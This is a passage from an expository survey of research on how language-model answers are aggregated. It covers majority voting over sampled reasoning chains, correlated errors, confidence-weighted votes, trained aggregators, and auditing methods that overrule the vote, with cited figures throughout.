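Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into steps and running RobustRAG on each. The system would first identify the director and then search for his mother. But the final answer would have a guarantee only if every step did. If each step independently had a 38% chance of being certified, both would be certified about 14% of the time.

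MADAM-RAG could also connect the two passages across rounds. The first agent could report that Żuławski directed the film, and the aggregator could include his name in its summary. The agent with the second passage could then name his mother in the next round. This depends on the aggregator passing on a fact from an agent that could not answer the question, but the worked example in its prompt dismisses such an agent.

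## When most of the sampled answers share the same error

A false answer can win a count even if nobody has planted a document, because most of a model's chains may share the same error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample independently has a 40% chance of being right. The chance that at least two of three samples are right is

$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.352$$

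Voting therefore does worse than a single sample, and a vote of five does even worse. The last column below shows how voting helps when the errors are spread out. In that column, the right answer has a 30% chance, seven wrong answers have a 10% chance each, and ties are broken at random.

| Samples | 40% right, one wrong answer | 30% right, seven wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
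| 3 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.434 |

With many samples, the right answer can win the vote with less than a 50% chance of appearing in each sample, as long as it is more likely than any single wrong answer.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi measured how often a model's wrong answers coincide. The main test used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can run with extended reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Qwen3 still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem with reasoning off, compared with 6,300 with it on, so the test compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

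Althoubi drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. Half of the study's 74,944 samples came from Qwen3 and the rest from four other models. If a problem has $n$ wrong samples and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, its collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

The index is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples are right, four give one wrong answer and two give another. The index is then (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47, and the most common wrong answer beats the right one by four votes to two. If all six wrong samples had differed, the index would have been 0 and the right answer would have won with two votes.

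The table gives the average index for each benchmark. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA Diamond has four-option questions on graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions on many subjects.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
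| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce such a result about once in 1,000 tries, but they come from only two models, and four of the ten differences could be zero when considered individually. The two modes also made errors on different problems. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers on 25 problems with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Nine comparisons had enough problems left, and reasoning again raised the index in all nine.

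Althoubi also reports that the smaller model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning enabled and 522 without it. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes would give fewer distinct answers anyway.

Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which similar errors could make the vote wrong. If most of the samples are right, the vote will be right even if all the wrong ones agree. Fewer than half of the samples were right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. Althoubi treats these as the problems that a vote could decide, but they include some with no right samples, which no vote could get right.

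The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Voting raised the smaller model's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. The second gain is three times as large, but the model also made three times as many errors with reasoning off, so voting removed a similar share of them in each mode (31% with reasoning on and 32% with it off). The effects were less balanced on the other four benchmarks, where voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

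A more direct test used problems where some, but fewer than half, of the sampled answers were right. Voting gave the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. This difference is consistent with similar errors making voting less effective, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

### Voting can harm most questions and still raise accuracy

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the questions on which a vote among sampled answers was less likely to be right than a single sample. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times.

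| Model | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, vote of 64 | Questions on which voting lowered the chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting made a correct answer less likely on most of the questions, yet overall accuracy rose. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of six questions, where one wrong answer is more common, and a 60% chance on each of four others. One sample per question gives an average accuracy of 36%. A vote over a very large number of samples gets the first six wrong and the other four right, which raises accuracy to 40%.

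The gains can also be larger than the losses. Voting does lasting harm only when some wrong answer is more common than the right one, so the right answer starts below 50% and can lose fewer than 50 points. On a question with four options, the right answer can lead with just over 25% and gain almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

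The 56.6% counts a question on which the chance of a right answer fell from 5% to zero the same as one on which it fell from 45% to zero, so it doesn't measure the share of right answers lost to voting. Voting is still the better choice for someone who cares only about the total score. The harm matters more to someone with one hard question, who may take a large majority as confirmation. Llama's figures are also less surprising than Qwen's, since guessing would give 25% accuracy and Llama's accuracy was already close to that.

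Bahuguna then looked for a way to tell, with little computation, which questions would benefit. One rule drew eight samples and kept their most common answer if at least 75% agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote of 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always taking 64 samples. It used only 63% and 71% as many samples, so the rule saved computation but did not prevent the harm.

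Agreement was a poor guide to correctness because large majorities were often wrong. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right on 52.5% of questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples were more divided, although only 35 questions had this much agreement.

The other rule used token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It also did no better than voting, apart from differences of about 0.1 points or less. Bahuguna attributed this failure to averaging over all the tokens in a chain. The chains had a mean length of about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

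### Weighting votes by the model's confidence

A vote could still pick the right answer if right answers carried more weight than wrong ones. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two possible answers, where each sample has a 60% chance of being right. A plain vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten would be enough if every right answer counted double.

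A real system does not know which answers are right, so Taubenfeld and colleagues have the model rate its own chains. If chain $i$ gets a confidence score $c_i$, its vote has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j / T)}$$

A small $T$ gives the most confident chain nearly all the weight, and a large $T$ makes the votes nearly equal. In the earlier cyclist problem, suppose two chains give the wrong answer, 40, with a confidence of 0.5 each, and one gives the right answer, 25, with a confidence of 0.9. With $T = 1$, the wrong answer wins by 0.57 to 0.43. With $T = 0.5$, the right answer wins by 0.53 to 0.47.

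The best score was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Across nine open models and four benchmarks, weighting ten samples by this score raised accuracy by 1.1% relative to a plain vote. A plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match this, so the main benefit was reaching the same accuracy with less computation.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also explain why a confidence score can match a model's accuracy and still be useless for weighting votes. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones. Its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but every answer to the same question gets the same weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one. Their best confidence score ranked a right answer above a wrong answer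 to the same question 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bahuguna measured the gap between the log-probability of the option that Qwen2.5-7B chose and that of the next most likely option. The gap was very large for 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones, but it helped tell right from wrong only between different questions. Within the same question, Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong samples. Samples that disagreed with the majority usually had just as large a gap at the final token, perhaps because the preceding reasoning chain had already determined the answer.

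In Althoubi's 280 comparisons, no confidence-weighted vote beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five comparisons had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, so the weights rarely changed the result.

When the two votes differed, however, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the remaining cases, the weighted vote's net gain was about 0.2 percentage points overall. The individual tests were too small to detect such a gain, so the study is better evidence of a small benefit than of no benefit.

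The gain was also small in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), where a plain vote of 16 samples scored 78.59% on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and a confidence-weighted vote scored 79.05%. A perfect choice among the samples (the oracle score) would have reached 87.19%, so weighting achieved only about a twentieth of the possible gain.

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a much larger average gain of 5.4% over the plain vote, using a weight that accounts for how confidence changes during a chain. In the same tests, a weight based on average confidence was only about 0.6% better than the plain vote. Althoubi did not test any signals that tracked such changes, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. An independent test of the weight that gained 5.4% would be useful, since ordinary confidence scores have improved so little on the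 plain vote.

All these weights come from the model that made the mistake. If the model is strongly biased toward a false answer, it may rate that answer highly every time. The retrieved evidence that He and colleagues used as a weight at least comes from outside the model. Another model that reads the chains can also reject the majority's answer.

### Errors that appear in every sample

No weighting can help when every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer and 15 random samples, and counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if an entailment model judged that all 16 meant the same thing.

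They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Self-consistent errors, which most of the samples share, are also harder to detect. Semantic entropy groups samples by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, its AUC was 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, which is no better than guessing. This follows almost from the definition, since a self-consistent error has no spread to measure. The drop in other detectors is more informative. The AUC of a classifier trained on the model's internal activity fell from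 0.92 to 0.79, even though the classifier did not count agreement between samples.

Tan, Sun and colleagues raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 by adding a classifier that used a second model's internal activity as it read the answer. They had noticed that different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

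*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found more overlap in models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions than chance would predict. In a small test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same 15 GPQA Diamond questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Based on how often each model picked each letter, one would expect about five matches. Two other Claude models also shared errors with GPT-4.1, though for the largest, Opus 4.7, the overlap could be due to chance.

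The two results are compatible. Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and each had just three wrong options to choose from, so their answers were much more likely to match than on open-ended questions. A second model can expose some repeated errors, but its agreement with the first is not independent confirmation. The two models may have learned the same misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

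### High agreement on hard questions

Ding's main study used 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, was about as accurate overall on the same questions, but its samples agreed less often. When at least 80% of them agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time.

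These prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the 48% figure may be too high for systems that vote over chains. In another of Ding's comparisons, asking GPT-4.1 mini for its reasoning lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

The data came from 53 people completing a graduate course assignment, who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Nobody recorded the exact model versions or when the samples were drawn. Ding repeated part of the study on 48 questions with recorded model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, averaging 89% against 82%, and both models were right on 48% of questions. The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement was a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1.

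Some of the agreement may have come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions. These estimates are rough. If a model's samples agree on option B, moving that option to another position can show whether they agree on its content or its letter.

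### What agreement is worth as evidence

Newer and more accurate models show the same problem on a smaller scale. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, most of them from professional exams. They changed the questions, for example by rewording them, translating them or reordering the options, rather than only sampling repeatedly. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

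| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 60% of the wrong answers had high consistency, but 94% of the highly consistent answers were right. Both figures are possible because these models were usually right and usually consistent. Someone who accepted only the highly consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third and still accept most of the errors.

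Disagreement among the sampled answers was much stronger evidence of an error than agreement was of a right answer. In the same counts, high consistency occurred with 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones, so it was only about 1.5 times as likely when the answer was right. Low consistency occurred with 39.8% of wrong answers and 7.5% of right ones, so it was about 5.3 times as likely when the answer was wrong.

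How far to trust a consistent answer also depends on how often the model is right on such questions. In this test, high consistency raised the chance of a right answer from 91% to 94%. If a model were right only half the time and the same ratio of 1.5 applied, high consistency would raise the chance to about 61%. Ding's and Bahuguna's results suggest that the ratio can be even lower on hard science questions.

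A system can still stop sampling once the answers agree. In Ding's simulation, this cut the number of samples by 60% without changing the error rate. The system can also treat disagreement as a reason to search again, abstain or ask a person. But it should not treat agreement as proof that an answer needs no checking. Zhang and colleagues recommend first measuring how many errors remain among the consistent answers on a small set of questions with known answers.

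The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. The papers by Althoubi, Bahuguna and Ding are all single-author preprints, although a workshop accepted the first version of Bahuguna's. That version included the figures for harm but not the later test of certainty at the final token. All three papers mainly test mathematics and science questions, and none uses retrieval.

Retrieval may supply a fact that all the chains lacked, or it may give them all the same bad passage. If ten chains all use the 2012 zolpidem leaflet, their agreement would depend on one outdated source. Running separate searches for each chain, as Yoran and colleagues did, could bring in other sources, unless the searches all return the same leaflet.

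## Models trained or prompted to overrule the vote

The second model in Yoran and colleagues' multi-chain reasoning could overrule a vote, but it relied on a prompt with worked examples. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model for the task with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

### Training an aggregator

The aggregator, AggLM, is a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. It reads a mathematics problem and eight solutions to it, reasons about them, and writes a final solution. The prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of the eight may be correct. In training, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A correct final answer therefore earns the same reward whether AggLM copies a correct solution, repairs a faulty one or solves the problem from scratch.

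For each set of solutions, AggLM makes eight attempts. Training raises the probability of attempts that score above the average of the eight and lowers the probability of the rest. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, and those two become more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt's score equals the average, and the model learns almost nothing from that set.

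The mix of training sets therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if the most common answer among its eight solutions is wrong, and easy otherwise. Hard sets alone give few rewards, while using every easy set fills the training with examples that a vote would get right anyway. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones. The model trained on this mix averaged 46.5% accuracy on four contests, compared with 41.7% for hard sets alone, 43.0% with all the easy sets and 41.5% before training. The exact proportion was not critical, since adding only one easy set for every twenty hard ones gave 45.7%.

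The contests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), each with 30 problems. The untrained aggregator in the table uses the same model and prompt as the trained one.

| Contest | One solution | Vote of eight | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
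| HMMT 2024 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |

Prompting alone was no better than voting overall, but AggLM beat the vote on every contest. It solved about five more of the 120 problems than voting did, and Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They tested 16 sets of solutions for each problem, which reduces noise from sampling solutions but not from the choice of problems. When the larger Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, AggLM beat the vote by 8.4 and 4.3 points on the two HMMT contests, but by no more than about one point on AIME.

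The gain does not seem to come from more mathematics training. Zhao and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve the same problems directly, and its accuracy with one solution changed by −1.1 to +4.7 points, leaving it far below AggLM.

AggLM's lead was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and it disappeared when that answer had many. This fits the purpose of the training, because a correct answer is most likely to be in the minority when the votes are spread out. But in many of these cases, none of the candidate solutions is right. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which all eight candidate solutions to a geometry problem were wrong and AggLM still wrote the correct answer, 510. They present this as combining useful strategies from the candidates. AggLM could also have ignored the candidates and solved the problem itself, and they did not test how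 often it would have succeeded without seeing them.

### Whether the candidates help

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, made this comparison with an untrained aggregator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on problems from the 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. Each of 472 sets contained four candidate solutions, cut off at their first answer. The model answered each problem once with the full candidates, once with only their answers, and once with no candidates, under the same output limit each time.

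| Right candidates among the four | Full candidates | Answers only | No candidates | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, the model found the right answer 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the candidates, so seeing them lowered its accuracy on average. Without that comparison, the 15.5% could be mistaken for skilful recombination. The drop narrowly passed the significance test (p = 0.0236 against a threshold of 0.025), and accuracy differed between the two conditions on only about 20 of the 55 problems. Farmanfarmaian had also added HMMT because the AIME result was inconclusive. A rule set in advance allowed this, but the statistical correction for it was added after the data were collected.

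When two or more candidates were right, the model did much better than a fresh attempt. A vote scored higher than the model and needed no further model call, though the gap between them could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Overruling the vote was most useful when exactly one candidate was right, but in that case the advantage over a fresh attempt was not statistically significant. In ordinary use, a system cannot tell how many candidates are right, because it does not know the correct answer.

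The model often seemed to copy one of the candidate answers. When all the candidates for an AIME problem were wrong, 84.5% of the model's wrong answers matched one of them. When it wasn't shown the candidates, 37.1% of its wrong answers still matched one, since the model tends to repeat its own errors.

Irrelevant solutions lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so copying from relevant solutions cannot be the whole explanation. In a rerun, the model was right 29.1% of the time with no candidates, 17.3% with wrong candidates for the same problem, and 12.7% with solutions to other problems. In the last case, more than half of its wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. The length of the input or the instruction to review solutions may also have lowered accuracy.

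The model also wrote much less when it had candidates. With four wrong candidates, it read about 18,700 tokens and wrote 1,700 on average, while a fresh attempt read about 200 and wrote 8,300. In a smaller timing test, aggregation took 13.9 seconds, not counting the time to produce the candidates, and the fresh attempt took 55.8 seconds. The candidates may therefore have done harm partly by leading the model to stop working on the problem too soon.

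The model could still combine very simple information from different solutions. In an artificial task, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and each number appeared in a different wrong candidate. The model answered 76.7% of these questions correctly with the full candidates and none in the other two conditions. The task did not measure how often the model combined information on contest problems.

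The advantage of full candidates over answers alone in sets with two or more right candidates depended on the scoring rule. Farmanfarmaian originally scored the first answer in each response, which can be an intermediate value or a candidate's answer that the model mentions before giving its own. When a rerun scored the final answer instead, the advantage fell from 16.1 points to 0.8. The text of the solutions may therefore have added nothing in those sets beyond the list of answers, which is all that voting uses. The main results held, though the loss with four wrong candidates grew from 11.8 to 15.9 points and the gain with two or more right ones shrank from 29.0 to 24.2.

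These results come from one small model that was not trained to aggregate solutions. AggLM's training included sets of candidate solutions that were all wrong and rewarded it for solving the problem anyway, so it may have learned when to disregard the candidates. Running the same three conditions on AggLM would test this.

### Rescues and regressions

An aggregator that overrules the vote can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions on $N$ questions, accuracy changes by

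$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

Suppose a vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two methods overrule some of its answers:

| | Rescues | Regressions | One wrong answer to another | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Method B | 3 | 0 | 1 | +3 points |

Method A corrects 10 of the vote's 20 errors but also changes 10 right answers to wrong ones, so it gains nothing overall. Method B is better, although it corrects only three errors.

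Ma and Zhang tested three ways of overruling a vote of 16 answers, using 150 contest problems and three open reasoning models: R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. They sampled eight more answers from the same model, ran eight programs that the model wrote to compute the answer, or sampled eight answers from a different model, the helper. The new answer replaced the voted answer only if enough of the eight agreed on it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the helper rows averaged over three pairs of models.

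| Source of the eight answers | 5 must agree | 6 must agree | 7 must agree | All 8 must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| More accurate helper | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the outcome. When the vote was wrong and five of the eight new answers had to agree, the new answers confirmed the wrong answer in 31% of cases, failed to agree on any answer in 60%, and overruled the vote in under 5%.

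Programs did better. When six matching programs were required to overrule the vote instead of five, regressions fell from 0.67 per 100 questions to none, while rescues fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. But a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, and the stricter rules left few cases to judge. When all eight programs had to agree, they overruled the vote on only eight distinct questions.

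A more accurate helper gave the largest gains, but much of the improvement came from using a better model. R1-8B alone scored 69.6% with 16 answers. With Qwen3-30B as its helper and five matching answers required, it scored 83.6%. A plain vote of Qwen3-30B's eight answers scored 84.0%, so R1-8B's 16 answers took extra computation but did not improve accuracy. Stricter rules lowered the combined score because they kept more of R1-8B's mistakes. The two stronger models together scored up to 1.8 points higher than Qwen3-30B with 16 answers, but this could be chance. Ma and Zhang recommend trying the stronger model alone before building a system to correct the weaker one.

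When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the original 16 in only 43% of cases. A method that can only choose among existing answers cannot correct the other 57%. It can still replace a right answer with a wrong one whenever the vote is right but not unanimous.

### Merging the chains into one graph

All these methods judge the result by its final answer, and a reader would have to read the chains to learn why one answer won. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) count agreement on each step instead. They sample three chains from each of four open models. Another language model splits each chain into steps and records which earlier steps each one relies on. Software groups steps with similar embeddings, a language model checks that the steps in a group make the same claim, and the system merges them into one graph.

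A fact taken from the question gets a weight equal to the share of chains that state it. Any other step $c$ gets the weight

$$W(c) = \alpha(c) \max_h \phi(h)$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of chains that state the step and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of the steps in $h$, one of the sets of premises that chains give for it. The same formula gives each answer a weight, and the answer with the highest weight wins.

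As a simplified example, suppose that twelve chains all state the same starting facts but split evenly between two answers. The first answer relies on a calculation that appears in two chains, so the calculation has a weight of 2/12, or 0.17, and the answer has a weight of 6/12 × 0.17, or 0.08. The second answer relies on a calculation that appears in five chains, which gives that answer a weight of 0.21, so it wins. It would still win with five votes to the first answer's seven, by 0.17 to 0.10.

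In a similar but real tie about US tax law, the wrong answer depended on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that only two chains had made.

Over seven benchmarks, the method scored 69.4% and a plain vote of the same chains scored 69.0%. Two methods in which the models read each other's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%. In 4,857 cases, the graph corrected a wrong vote 110 times and overturned a correct one 91 times, which Ma and Zhang call rescues and regressions. The difference could easily be chance. The results were better on questions about law, science and medicine, with 58 rescues and 33 regressions (p = 0.011). On tied votes, which made up 5.3% of cases, the graph picked the right answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice.

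The method works best when correct chains share their steps. If they reach the right answer by different routes, each route gets a low weight. On logic questions whose right answer was "uncertain", where there are many ways to fail to prove something, the graph corrected one wrong vote and overturned nine correct ones. It also used 4.1 times as many tokens as the vote. When a smaller model extracted the steps, accuracy fell to 68.3%, below the vote's 68.9% in the same run.

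The weights determine the answer, so the graph shows why the system chose it. A reader can recompute the weights and find the step that decided the result. In this limited sense the graph is causally faithful. It does not show how each of the four models reached its own answer, because the extraction uses only what they wrote. The extraction is also imperfect. Human raters judged 64% of a sample of extracted steps fully grounded in the original chain, 32% partly grounded and 3% unsupported.

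Parulekar and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by several models gains weight just as a correct step does, so a high weight is not evidence that a step is correct. They suggest checking the steps with the highest weights separately.

The graph did make disagreements quicker to examine. Eighteen student volunteers looked for the main step behind the majority answer and the point where another answer diverged. They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs and 5.1 minutes with a vote tally and the twelve raw chains. They were right 82% of the time in both conditions.

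### Auditing the points where chains part

A model can also judge the disagreement directly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe AgentAuditor, which arranges several agents' reasoning chains in a tree. Chains share a path while their steps match and branch where they differ. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the question, the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch. The auditor repeats this until it reaches an answer.

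In one example, friends share cheese pizzas with 12 slices each and pepperoni pizzas with 8. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before calculating the number of pizzas, and another counts an extra person. The auditor rejects both branches and follows the agent that calculated 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas.

Yang and colleagues train the auditor on pairs of branches, one that leads to the right answer and one that does not. They balance the examples so that the more popular branch is not a reliable choice. Across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than a vote. The agents were small models from 2024, and the gain was smaller with stronger agents. On grade-school arithmetic, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the smallest Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B.

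On the same arithmetic problems, the auditor chose the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, and kept the right answer in 97% of cases where the majority was right. It would therefore be more accurate than the majority vote if there was at least one case of the first kind for every 24 of the second.

Yang and colleagues' results on TriviaQA show why rescues alone are a poor measure. They compared the auditor with an ordinary judge, a language model that reads the full chains and picks an answer. The published rates imply roughly these counts for 3,000 questions:

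| Method | Rescues | Regressions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote of three | – | – | 59.9% |
| Ordinary judge | 152 | 192 | 58.5% |
| Auditor, prompt only | 105 | 73 | 60.9% |
| Auditor, trained | 137 | 32 | 63.4% |

The ordinary judge corrected more wrong votes than the trained auditor did, but it lowered accuracy because it also overturned many more right ones. The trained auditor gained mostly by leaving right votes alone. For 76% of the vote's errors, neither could recover the right answer because none of the three agents had given it.

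The audit record shows where the reasoning chains diverged, what text the auditor read and which branch it picked. This explains the answer less well than the weighted graph does, because a language model makes each choice and the record does not show which part of the text determined it. The auditor's prompt instructs it to judge the quality of the reasoning rather than its popularity, but also lists how many agents support each branch and which answers they reached. The auditor could therefore pick the branch with the most support, or the one whose answer matches what it would have given on its own. When the surviving branches disagree, AgentAuditor can also have the auditor solve the problem from scratch or fall back on the majority answer, in which case the steps in the tree may not explain the result.

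In one test, changing only the order of the branches altered 11.9% of the trained auditor's decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA. Accuracy hardly changed, but the content of the branches cannot fully explain the auditor's choices on those questions. Yang and colleagues warn that a structured audit may look more reliable than a vote and lead users to trust it too much. Changing the numbers of supporting agents but not the steps would test whether the auditor judges the reasoning or counts votes.
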